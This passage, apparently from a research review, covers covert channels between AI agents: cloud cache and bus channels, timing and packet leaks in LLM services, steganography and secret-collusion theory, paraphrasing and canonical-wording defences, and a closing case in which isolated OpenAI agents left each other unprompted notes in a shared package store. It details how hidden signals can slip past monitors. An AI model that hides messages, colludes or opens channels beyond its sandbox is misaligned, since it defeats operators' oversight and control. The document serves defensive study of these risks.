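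Placement may be a smaller obstacle for AI agents. A spy usually has to share a machine with one particular target, but if many agents hold the same information, sharing a machine with any of them could be useful. Suppose an operator places 100 agents at random on 1,000 machines. Any two particular agents have a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a machine, but 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, so on average about five pairs would share one. Packing the agents onto as few machines as possible would create many more such pairs.

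Background load slows a channel by adding noise. In a laboratory test by Maurice and colleagues, one memory-intensive program cut the rate from 601,000 bits per second to 288,000. On EC2, a channel that was already running kept working when a third virtual machine was under extreme load. But if that load was present from the start, the sender and receiver could not agree on which parts of the cache to use.

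Synchronisation is also difficult. Two programs on an ordinary computer can read the same processor cycle counter, but a hypervisor adjusts this counter separately for each virtual machine. Maurice and colleagues say that virtual machines typically share only clocks accurate to a few milliseconds. If the hypervisor pauses the receiver, some bits go unread, and if it pauses the sender, the receiver records bits that nobody sent. Either error shifts all the bits that follow. When the researchers sent a picture without correcting for these errors, it arrived unrecognisable.

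Published error rates can understate the effect of a missing bit. In the 2025 NVLink study, Zhang and colleagues counted the fewest single-bit changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn the received message into the original. By this measure, one missing bit is one error, even if it makes the receiver misread the rest of the message. Maurice and colleagues criticised an earlier cache channel's reported 1% error rate on these grounds.

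A channel may also need a warm-up. The first transmission through host memory between GPUs had an error rate of about 48%, no better than guessing. The paper reports this rate separately from those achieved after calibration.

Noise and interruptions can greatly reduce the rate of a covert channel, as Wu and colleagues' work on the memory bus shows. Under simple laboratory conditions, they estimated a raw rate of more than 38,000 bits per second. A reliable channel between virtual machines carried 747 bits per second in the laboratory and 108 on EC2, so the raw estimate was more than 350 times the EC2 rate. Even at the EC2 rate, the channel could send a 128-bit key in about 1.2 seconds.

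### Isolation in current clouds

Cloud isolation mainly protects customers from one another. Hyperthreading runs two programs on one core at once. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2012 that operators of virtual machines commonly turned it off for security, but it has not disappeared from the cloud. According to Amazon, the virtual processors that Maurice and colleagues rented were hyperthreads. Reserving a whole core for one customer keeps other customers out of its smallest caches, but that customer's own agents might still share them, and all the cores may share a larger cache.

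Cloud providers also commonly turn off memory deduplication, in which a host stores one copy of data that several virtual machines have in common. Deduplication saves memory, but it lets a virtual machine tell from timing whether a neighbour has recently used the same data. Turning it off removes some of the fastest and most precise cache channels. Maurice and colleagues designed their channel to work without shared memory, so this would not affect it.

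Isolation is less settled for accelerators such as GPUs. A provider can give each virtual machine a whole GPU, but the NVLink results show that it also has to consider the links between GPUs. Nvidia has released a driver update that can restrict access to the leaky counters. However, Zhang and colleagues found that major cloud providers let customers choose the driver version, so a provider can't rely on the update to protect other customers.

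In *PolicySniff*, hardware partitions within a GPU hid an AI agent's activity, but *PAGE404* (2026) describes two covert channels between Nvidia's hardware partitions, called MIG. One uses hardware counters that track memory accesses, and the other uses driver software that serves all the partitions. The papers tested different resources, so an operator can't assume that a partition that blocks one channel will block the others.

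Ristenpart and colleagues concluded that the only complete protection at the time was to avoid co-residence. They proposed letting customers reserve machines for their own use and pay for any unused space. With ideal placement, that space would never cost more than one extra machine for each type of virtual machine. Amazon later offered dedicated instances on this principle. In January 2012 these cost 23.5% more per hour, plus a fee of $10 per hour in each region, so a customer with 20 small virtual machines paid about seven times the normal price.

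Dedicated machines exclude other customers, but they don't separate one customer's virtual machines from each other. They may even make it easier to place those virtual machines together. Maurice and colleagues rented a dedicated host to ensure that the sender and receiver ran on the same physical machine. An operator who wants to isolate its own agents would need a separate machine for each agent. Ristenpart and colleagues never saw more than eight small virtual machines on one physical machine, so full separation on that hardware could have required eight times as many machines.

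Wu and colleagues suggested a cheaper compromise, in which at most two customers share a server and the pairs are fixed in advance. An operator could adapt this for AI agents by grouping those that already have access to the same secrets, since they would gain less from a covert channel. Wu and colleagues also proposed that the hypervisor use the processor's built-in counters to watch for unusual cache or bus activity, then move suspicious virtual machines to separate hardware. A false alarm would do little harm, because an innocent program could keep running after the move.

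## Timing leaks in language-model services

An observer can sometimes learn about other people's requests to a language model by sending ordinary requests to the same service or by watching its encrypted responses cross a network. Neither method requires running code on the hardware that serves those requests. Researchers have demonstrated these side channels in commercial services since 2024, and several companies have changed their systems in response.

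### How a service handles many requests

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes a whole prompt at once to produce the first token of the answer, then generates the rest one after another.

Sun and Xiao (2026) write in *Where the Savings Go* that most serving programs batch customers' requests into steps, each with room for a limited number of tokens. On one of their test machines, the limit in vLLM, an open-source serving program, was 2,048 tokens. Requests that don't fit must wait, so a long prompt delays the requests behind it. Long answers also take longer to generate. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimated the number of tokens in an answer from the total response time. For a translation, that number can reveal the output language.

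A prompt cache stores the intermediate results a model computes for each token. These results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the service can compute the results for that text once and reuse them. A difference in the first word prevents any reuse. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that caching can cut the time before the first token appears by up to 80%. A fast response therefore suggests a cache hit, meaning that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The 2026 paper *Governing the KV Cache* describes caches that look up entries by their text alone, with no record of which customer sent it, so the earlier prompt may have come from a different customer.

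A streaming service sends each token to the user as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides each token's content but not its length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. Anyone on the network path can see the size of each packet and when it was sent. If every packet holds one token, the packet sizes reveal the length of each token.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by using a faster method to draft several tokens ahead. The main model checks the drafted tokens together and keeps those that pass. Drafts of predictable text pass more often, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. The sizes of the bursts and the gaps between them therefore depend on the text.

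### An audit of commercial services

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 companies that offer access to language models for prompt caching (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and timed the response. The researchers also timed new random prompts for comparison. They collected 250 response times for each kind of prompt and counted a provider as caching only if the difference between the two sets had less than about a one in 100 million probability of arising by chance.

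Tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache, although at OpenAI this affected only a model that turns text into numbers for uses such as search. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models tested shared a cache only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had stated.

Gu and colleagues used average precision to measure how reliably an attacker could recognise a cache hit. A perfect attacker scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 in this test. Attacks on most services scored around 0.8. DeepSeek also cached prompts, but kept each user's cache separate. Its response times showed no detectable difference between cache hits and misses, even for a user's own prompts, so caching doesn't always produce a measurable timing leak.

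The researchers told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the model with the shared cache.

Gu and colleagues could test whether someone had sent a particular text, but they couldn't recover a text they didn't already have. To do that, an attacker would have to guess one token at a time, and the time saved by one extra token was too small to detect reliably. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much because the service caches each guess, so a fast second response may only mean that the attacker sent the same guess before.

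### Recovering prompts in the laboratory

Other researchers did recover unknown prompts under more favourable conditions. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) is an early account of timing leaks from shared caches. Gu and colleagues doubted that its attack threatened real services at the time, because it ran without network delays and needed more than 200 measurements per token.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the order of responses instead of their speed. SGLang, another open-source serving program, can answer waiting requests in order of how much of their text is already in the cache. A guess that matches somebody's prompt then moves ahead of guesses that don't. The researchers tested this with simulated customers and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a single GPU.

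Researchers with no prior knowledge of a prompt recovered all or part of it in 95% of cases, and on average 81% of the text. When they knew the template a customer had filled in, they recovered 99% of what the customer had added. In one example, they used 60 requests to recover a person's gender, age, weight and height from a prompt asking for a fitness plan.

The attack was easier on a single GPU because every guess reached the right cache. In a large service with many servers, a guess may go to one that never saw the prompt. The attack recovered less text with more than 200 simulated customers, because their requests pushed older text out of memory. Wu and colleagues reported the leak to SGLang's developers and to OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. By the time of publication, ByteDance had acknowledged it and SGLang's developers were discussing changes.

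### Why hiding a cache hit isn't enough

*CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the difference in response time between cached and uncached prompts disappears as a server gets busier, because time spent waiting for other requests outweighs the time saved by caching. This suggests that busy services are fairly safe. Gu and colleagues mention a possible defence in which the operator delays cache hits so that they look like misses. Customers would lose the faster responses, but the provider would still save processing time.

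Sun and Xiao showed that neither a heavy load nor a delay is reliable protection, because the time saved by a match also lets the requests queued behind it finish sooner. On an otherwise idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker who sent those requests could detect the match without looking at the response to the matching prompt.

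The measure of success was the attacker's "advantage", which is the probability of answering "cached" when a text is in the cache minus the probability of the same answer when it isn't. A perfect attacker scores 1 and a guesser scores 0. One attempt at a 1,024-token text gave an advantage of at least 0.98 with recorded traffic from a real service running in the background at up to half of the server's capacity. Using the response time of the matching prompt itself gave at most 0.19.

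The attack worked less well on larger or busier systems. With four servers it scored 0.60 to 0.71 for texts of that length, even though the system sent matching prompts to the same server. At three quarters of capacity, scores on a single server ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the text had sometimes left the cache before the attacker checked for it. Sun and Xiao didn't test any commercial service, so they don't know how well the attack would work on one.

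Their results are still a serious problem for defences that keep a shared cache and try to disguise its use. When they simulated a service that perfectly hid the cache hit itself, the attacker's other requests still revealed it with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. Random delays could reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, but they had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the length of the match. Such delays could cancel out the benefit of caching for users waiting for an answer to start.

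Sun and Xiao also proved a more general limit. If an attacker must see the same thing whether or not anyone else has sent a text (noninterference applied to a cache), then ordinary customers can't benefit from text that others have cached, because any benefit they could notice would reveal that someone else had sent it. The provider can still save computation, but it has to release every response as late as it would have without sharing. Because it doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, it has to add a safety margin to every step that might contain a cache hit.

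### Leaks in encrypted responses

The first well-known attack on streamed answers used packet sizes. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues worked out the length of each token in an encrypted answer, then used a specially trained language model to turn the sequence of lengths into plausible sentences. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, responded by adding a random amount of text to each streamed token.

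McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried to identify the topic of a conversation rather than reconstruct the answer. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one up to 100 times to 28 models from different providers. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. For each model, they trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

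The best classifier had an average precision of at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% with sizes alone but only 64% with timing alone. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, which hides the lengths of individual words. The best score against it was 83.5%, and timing was slightly more useful than size.

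A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare topic, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find at least 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. That projection is hard to establish from 11,716 unrelated questions, some of which they had used for training, and they advised interpreting it cautiously. They also tested only one topic. But their classifiers improved with more data, and an internet provider or a government could collect far more than they did.

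The researchers began informing providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced defences by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to act or didn't reply. According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, there was no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model that was particularly hard to protect:

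| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Insert extra packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

None of the defences closed the leak. Adding random text hides the length of each token but leaves the timing unchanged. Sending tokens in groups of five worked much better for most of the other models tested, although Alibaba's models already sent more than four tokens at a time and the attack still scored 99% against them. McDonald and Bar Or thought that random padding probably made the known attacks impractical, but that better attacks might overcome it. Sending packets of one size at a constant rate would give stronger protection, but it would slow answers and increase traffic.

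Speculative decoding adds another pattern to the stream. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) considers an eavesdropper, such as a compromised router, who sees the size of each packet and the gaps between them. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy in identifying users' queries from such patterns. It doesn't class this as purely a timing leak, because the packet sizes show how many drafted tokens the model accepted. A service that hides packet sizes but still sends each burst immediately would leave some of the pattern visible.

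### Separate caches and what they cost

The most dependable fix for a shared prompt cache is to stop sharing it. Under their current policies, the largest providers do this between customers:

- OpenAI limits reuse to a single organisation. A developer can also give each of its own users a separate key, which OpenAI recommends for preventing "cache-hit probing".
- Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes caches that are separate for each organisation and, on some platforms, for each workspace within it.
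- Microsoft's *prompt caching* documentation rules out sharing between subscriptions to its Azure cloud.

These boundaries fail if several customers reach the provider through one account. Sun, Cai and colleagues (*KeyPooling*, 2026) studied relays, which are companies that pass their customers' requests on to model providers. On OpenRouter, a large relay, they found that one account could detect another's cached text through 12 of 28 model listings, which carried about a third of the traffic they considered. They didn't need to time anything, because the response includes the number of cached tokens so that customers can check their bills.

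A relay can't always fix this by opening more accounts. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers would have to make some of them share workspaces. Sun and colleagues recommend attaching each customer's identity to every use of the cache and passing it through to the provider.

Estimates of how much efficiency is lost by separating users' caches vary widely. *CachePrune* (2026) reports that ending all sharing between users removes most of the efficiency gain from caching. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a system that shares only text it classes as harmless. That system handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as designs with stricter separation. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different users rarely send prompts that begin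 with the same long text.

The added cost of giving each customer a separate cache depends largely on how much text customers have in common. At OpenAI's usual prices for its newer models, storing a long text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price, and each later use costs a tenth of it. If ten requests begin with the same text, processing that text therefore costs 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of ten times. Separate caches preserve this discount if one customer sends all ten requests, but remove it entirely if ten customers send one each.

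Sun and colleagues propose a compromise in which customers share a cache for public text, such as an application's standard instructions, but have separate caches for everything after it. In their model, this raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%. An attacker can still learn what is in the shared part, which matters if the choice of public text is private. In one of Sun and Xiao's tests, a customer's question caused the system to fetch one of four Wikipedia passages. On an idle server, an attacker who knew when the customer had asked could identify the passage in 97% of cases.

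Some leaks remained in late 2026. Relays could still merge their customers' caches, and padding had weakened but not stopped attacks on streamed answers. Sun and Xiao also found that vLLM, when running some newer model designs, had a delay of 11 to 25 milliseconds that could reveal cached text even when a request didn't reuse it. They hadn't yet tested systems in which many servers share one pool of cached text.

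### The gap between these leaks and coordination

None of these studies shows two model instances signalling to each other through response times or packet sizes. The exchange Downing describes between two models relied on rounding errors, not timing. The timing studies measured how well an outsider could recognise or recover somebody's text, so their scores don't show how fast two cooperating instances could communicate.

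Some of the defences assume that the people whose text leaks are ordinary customers, as they were in these experiments, rather than deliberate senders. Sun and Xiao's finding that separate caches stop the leak assumes that the timing and length of a customer's requests don't depend on the secret. An instance trying to signal would have no reason to keep them independent of the secret, and instances with separate caches may still wait in the same queue. The finding therefore offers little assurance against deliberate signalling.

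Receiving the signal is a bigger obstacle. The observer in the cache studies was a program that sent requests and recorded when the responses arrived, and in Whisper Leak it was software that recorded network traffic. A text-only instance can do neither, and the count of cached tokens goes to the program that made the request, not into the model's context. An agent whose sandbox lets its code call a model service can make much the same measurements as a customer in the cache studies. To observe another instance's encrypted answers, it would also need access to the network that carries them, which a well-designed sandbox should not provide.

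The attackers in these studies also didn't need a shared convention, because they either tested for a text they already had or looked for patterns they had learned from examples. None of the timing studies tested whether copies of one model would independently settle on a convention.

The providers' fixes mostly protect one organisation from another, but an operator's own instances usually belong to the same organisation. Gu and colleagues considered sharing within an organisation only a slight risk because its owner decides who can join. This is less reassuring for an operator that wants to keep its own agents apart. Such an operator could give them separate OpenAI keys or, on platforms that support them, separate Anthropic workspaces.

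Fully separating caches could make agents repeat a lot of computation because they often start with the same long instructions. Sun and colleagues examined 17 sets of instructions from public coding agents and found between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens of reusable text in each. An operator could share the cache for those instructions and separate it for everything after them. This would avoid most of the repeated computation while preventing agents from detecting each other's later text through cache hits.

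## Signals in what an AI writes and does

AI instances on separate machines with separate caches can still read what other instances write. Their work requires them to send each other summaries, reviews and requests, and the writer usually has some choice in these permitted messages. That choice can carry a signal even if every sentence is true and harmless. Unlike a timing channel, this method works between instances that can only read and write text.

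### How much a free choice can carry

By Shannon's formula, an agent with *N* equally acceptable answers can convey up to log₂ *N* bits by choosing one of them. If eight summaries of a report would all be accurate and clear, the agent's choice among them conveys at most three bits.

The same rule applies to length, order and whether to act at all. A summary that can be anywhere from 101 to 164 words long has 64 possible lengths, which can carry six bits. Five findings can appear in 120 orders, which can carry about 6.9 bits. An optional comment carries one bit, because the reader can also notice its absence. The bits from independent choices add up, so an agent that chooses among eight openings, orders five findings and decides whether to comment can send almost 11 bits per message.

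Some of the variety in a text comes from its subject and can't be used to hide a message. In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Anderson gives the example of a news agency, which has to report events more or less truthfully. The most it can hide is H(*E*) − H(*M*), where H(*E*) is the entropy of everything it could publish and H(*M*) is the part that the events account for. If there are 32 possible stories, eight for each of four equally likely events, the limit is 5 − 2 = 3 bits.

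In theory, an ordinary answer from a language model can hide hundreds of bits of data. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured the entropy of answers from a small version of Llama 2. Answers to general instructions averaged 1,274 characters and had 783 bits of entropy, while solutions to mathematics questions averaged 807 characters and 521 bits. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the best hiding schemes can use almost all of a response's entropy. At that limit, one general answer of average length could hold six 128-bit keys. Getting close to it requires knowing in detail how likely the model was to choose each word, which an instance that only reads the finished text probably wouldn't know.

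### The prisoners' problem

The theory of hidden messages in permitted text grew partly out of arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a 1978 US plan to let the Soviet Union check how many missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages would have carried digital signatures to prove they were genuine, but the signatures turned out to be able to hide information, at first only a couple of bits and later potentially a couple of hundred.

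In 1984 Simmons described the general situation as the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this because he hopes to fool one of them with a forgery, but he insists on reading everything. The prisoners have to plan an escape in messages that look innocent to him. They also want proof that each message is genuine, and they can hide their plans in the part of the message that supplies this proof.

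In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons explains that if a message has *r* bits of authentication, the prisoners can use *l* of them for a hidden message, which leaves only *r* − *l* bits to protect against forgery. The open message doesn't change. With 20 bits of authentication and eight hidden bits, for example, a forger's chance of guessing correctly would rise from about one in a million to one in 4,096.

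A passive warden only reads the messages and decides whether to raise the alarm, while an active warden also changes them. Anderson gives the example of US postal censors in the Second World War, who deleted the X's that lovers put in letters, moved the hands of watches and rephrased telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient, to whom the exact word evidently mattered, replied "is father dead or deceased?"

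An active warden who understands the communication as well as the prisoners do can block a hidden channel completely by replacing the hidden part with noise, provided that part separates cleanly from the rest. Often the hidden part is mixed in with the rest. If a prisoner can alter a picture slightly without spoiling it, the warden can too, but he doesn't know which alterations carry the message. In that case, Anderson concludes, the warden can only reduce the channel's capacity.

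### Telling hidden messages from ordinary text

A passive warden has to decide whether a message is ordinary or hides something. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a version of a paper from 1998, measures how difficult this is by comparing how often each possible message occurs in the two cases. Let P(*q*) be the probability of message *q* in ordinary text and S(*q*) its probability in text with a hidden message. The measure, called relative entropy, is

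D = Σ P(*q*) log₂ (P(*q*) / S(*q*)),

where the sum covers every message that can occur in ordinary text.

Suppose an honest agent uses four standard wordings equally often, and a signalling agent uses these four and four others, all equally often. Each standard wording has a probability of 1/4 in honest text and 1/8 in signalling text, so the relative entropy D is log₂ 2, or one bit. Cachin proved that a warden who never accuses an honest writer must miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−D), which here is one half. The warden can achieve this minimum by raising the alarm at any of the four nonstandard wordings. Over ten independent messages, the chance of missing the signalling agent falls to one in 1,024.

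If the signalling agent instead uses only the four standard wordings, each equally often, D is zero. The warden then learns nothing from reading the messages, but each message can still carry two bits.

The result depends on how accurately ordinary text is described. Cachin warned that encrypted messages are perfectly hidden under this definition if ordinary messages are random strings of bits, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange random strings.

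Nobody has a reliable description of ordinary text from AI systems. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting samples of a model's innocent reasoning requires already knowing which samples are innocent, which is what the samples were meant to help determine. Models also write differently from one another, so text from one may be a poor standard for another.

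They propose comparing readers instead. A message hides something if it helps its intended receiver more than it helps a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know the convention. Their score is

1 − (trusted reader's gain / receiver's gain).

In one test, messages from a model trained to use code words improved the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A trusted reader that knew some of the code words gained 37 points, for a score of 0.29. The score was 0.92 with a reader that knew none of them.

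This method can find a hidden message that looks normal, but the auditor must be able to show the message to both readers, test their decisions safely and see the effect soon afterwards. It also counts information as hidden only if the trusted reader misses it. In a test with loan applications, a model learned to write more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality. The trusted reader predicted the loan decisions as accurately as the receiver did, so the method found nothing hidden.

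### Secret collusion

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) applies the prisoners' problem to AI agents. It defines collusion as secret if the agents use steganography in harmless-looking messages to hide that they are departing from the designer's rules.

To exchange hidden messages, the agents need common knowledge of what the messages could be, how to write them and how to read them. This means that each agent knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on, although an approximate version may be enough. Agents that can't discuss a convention openly have to infer one from what they share. Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with a copy of itself on a simple convention about 56% of the time and on a complex one about 16%. Those figures are old, but they show that copies of a model can sometimes agree on a convention without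 communicating.

The agents also need an incentive. Motwani and colleagues divide an agent's objective into a primary goal and conditions on how the agent may achieve it. Say that honest work earns ten points, collusion raises this to 12, and getting caught costs five:

| Behaviour | Goal | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Open collusion | 12 | −5 | 7 |
| Secret collusion | 12 | 0 | 12 |

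Agents benefit from secret collusion whenever it helps them reach their goal and nobody detects it. A larger penalty makes open collusion less attractive but does not deter collusion that the monitor never detects. The agents need not intend to deceive anyone, since training that rewards results and punishes only visible rule-breaking could produce the same behaviour.

Motwani and colleagues review several ways to prevent secret collusion between agents. An operator can tell agents to communicate openly, but this works only if they obey. The operator can also restrict their access to outside tools, remove material about steganography from their training data, or limit what they can learn while in use. These measures make agents less useful to varying degrees, and a capable agent may work out a method its training data never described. Training agents not to hide messages is generally intractable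 if their common knowledge is large or unknown, because whether a sentence carries a hidden message depends on what its reader knows.

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues thought monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk, because models could not yet use advanced techniques. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren et al., 2026) found that some pairs of frontier models came to convey a withheld fact through messages that a monitor had approved.

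### Paraphrasing by another model

An operator can act as an active warden by having another model rewrite each message before it arrives. Roger and Greenblatt suggested using a weaker model, because it should be unable to read the hidden content and preserve it. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase answers, many of them from the stronger GPT-4, and tested this against the best hiding methods they could build. Some of these methods hid several bits in an answer, but paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than two bits, or about three bits per kilobyte of text.

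At three bits per kilobyte, a 128-bit key would need about 43 kilobytes of text, or roughly 7,000 words. That is long for a chatbot's message but not for the output of an agent that works all day. Roger and Greenblatt also acknowledged that advanced models might find better hiding methods than people can.

Paraphrasing had little effect on the quality of mathematical answers but reduced performance on general questions by 8%. At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing added only 5% to the cost of GPT-4's answers, but the answers would have taken about 50% longer to arrive.

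Some of an agent's choices are hard for a weaker paraphrasing model to change. If the agent picks a large prime number for encryption, the paraphraser may suspect a signal but be unable to produce a suitable replacement. The order of two steps in the agent's code may be arbitrary or essential, and a paraphraser that doesn't understand the program can't safely swap them.

Even after perfect paraphrasing, a writer can still send hidden information through its choice of meaning. Motwani and colleagues proved that the remaining capacity can be as high as the semantic entropy, which is the uncertainty about what the writer will say, regardless of wording. Suppose a writer can send three bits by choosing among eight acceptable summaries, four of which emphasise a project's cost and four its delays. Perfect paraphrasing removes the differences in wording within each group, but the choice between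 the groups still carries one bit. To remove that bit too, the paraphraser would have to choose what the summary emphasises, which might make the summary less useful.

A paraphraser can also make hidden content readable instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained one to reduce the receiver's advantage over the trusted reader, and penalized it for changing the receiver's answer. It almost eliminated the advantage and kept the information the receiver needed. Their test used a simple task about coin flips and a small set of code words, so this might be much harder with an unfamiliar convention in a long document.

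### What a passive monitor can miss

Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, tested how much private information an agent could leak to a receiver while a monitor read its messages. A small language model read made-up incident records and wrote short messages, which a program used to choose one of 16 routes for each incident. Each record also contained a private yes-or-no fact unrelated to the route.

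Researchers built a sender that generated up to 16 ordinary responses to each record and let a private fact influence which one it sent. A program that read these messages recovered the fact in all 8,192 test rounds. Routing accuracy was 98.60%, compared with 98.90% for an honest sender, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

The table scores how well the monitors distinguished these messages from honest ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect. The last column is for a second sender, which kept the overall mix of messages close to normal and still conveyed the fact in 97.7% of rounds.

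| Monitor | First sender | Second sender |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for unusual structure or wording | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Knows how the first sender chooses, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows how the first sender chooses, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |

A monitor that knew the method could therefore catch the first sender fairly reliably, given enough messages. The researchers gave this monitor more information than a real one would normally have, so these scores may be optimistic. They also proved that, in a balanced case, the first sender is harder to detect if the honest sender reveals less about the private fact. Their honest sender stated at least one private detail in 18.8% of its messages, despite instructions not to.

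More messages or better statistics can't solve the underlying problem. If a clerk ends half of all letters with "Regards" and half with "Best wishes", an auditor who counts the endings can't tell whether the clerk tosses a coin or chooses the ending based on a private fact that is true of half the customers. To find out, the auditor would have to compare each letter with that customer's private record.

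Pandey and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single message. A passive auditor who knows the exact mix of messages for each route can determine the total leak only if, for every route, either there is no further private information to leak or the honest sender has only one possible message.

### Fixed formats and canonical wording

An operator can create the second of these situations by removing the sender's choices. A fixed format, such as the templates in *AgenticOS*, gives the agent few options. With canonical wording, the agent writes freely, but a trusted program replaces all messages that mean the same thing with one standard text. If all eight summaries of a report would lead to the same decision, the receiver gets the same text for each, so the choice of summary can no longer carry the three bits.

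Pandey and colleagues tried this by reducing every message to the name of one of the 16 routes or a rejection. The receiver made the same decision as before in every test. The same program then identified the private fact correctly 49.95% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

With 17 possible outputs, a message can carry at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, but most of that is the route itself. The limit on the private fact is much stricter. If there is only one correct output for each incident, a sender that wants to signal has to make mistakes. For a private fact that is equally likely to be true or false on every route, the leak is at most

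2ε bits per message,

where ε is the share of messages with the wrong route. The sender in the test made mistakes in 1.40% of cases, so the limit was 0.028 bits. It applies however cleverly the sender encodes the fact, even if sender and receiver share a secret key.

This limit applies to a single message. If many messages depended on the same private fact, their limits could add up to a full bit after 36 messages. An operator would therefore have to watch for repeated mistakes as well as keep the error rate low.

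The bigger drawback is that many receivers need more than a code. An agent reviewing software has to explain what is wrong with it, which it can't do by picking from a list of 17 answers. Pandey and colleagues limit their guarantee to receivers that don't need free text.

Where free text is necessary, the operator can remove some of the choices in it. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is hard to paraphrase, such as an obscure example where a standard one exists. Agents could also take prime numbers from a common library and follow coding rules that leave fewer arbitrary options. Such rules reduce the number of acceptable answers, but the remaining ones are hard to count, so the operator can't put a definite cap on how much information the text could covertly carry.

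### How low a cap has to be

Limiting how much information a channel can carry doesn't necessarily limit the harm to the same degree. Schroeder de Witt compares an ordinary program with a strategic agent, each able to leak a little of a customer's data. The program doesn't select what it leaks by how harmful it is, but the agent can work out which fact would do the most damage, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and use the whole channel to send it.

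Schroeder de Witt argues that a cap supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on which harmful fact to communicate.
- The cap is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

Copies of a capable model share a great deal of knowledge and may well be strategic, so an operator who wants to isolate them would normally have to rely on the cap. Canonical wording allowed 0.028 bits per message, so a single message could carry far less than the one bit in a yes-or-no fact with even odds. Paraphrasing allowed three bits per kilobyte, so a message longer than about 340 characters could carry more than one bit.

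The cap must be even lower for a rare fact. A diagnosis that applies to one patient in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because a reader can already guess that a given patient doesn't have it. Schroeder de Witt therefore suggests that designers also limit the harm agents could do together if some information gets through.

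## What AI agents have done with shared resources

Two public cases, both from OpenAI's research systems, show AI agents communicating through resources that OpenAI did not intend for communication. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate left each other notes in a store of software packages, although nobody had asked them to communicate. In tests that OpenAI published in October 2026, researchers told agents in separate virtual machines to exchange secrets, and the agents did so through the hardware they shared. Both cases show that agents can communicate this way, but only the first also shows an inclination to do so, because it was unprompted.

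### The first notes

OpenAI's technical report on the first case describes a research environment that gave each agent its own container, with tools for running code and installing software. Some agents had limited web access and others were supposed to have none. OpenAI ran an internal package store, based on a product called Artifactory, so that the containers could get software packages published online without contacting outside sources directly. The agents shared a login for the store.

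On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store. The attempt failed but accidentally left a file in the store.

Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May, other agents exploring the store found notes like this and began to write their own, and the notes gradually became a message board. The agents didn't have to break into anything, because the shared login already let them write to the store.

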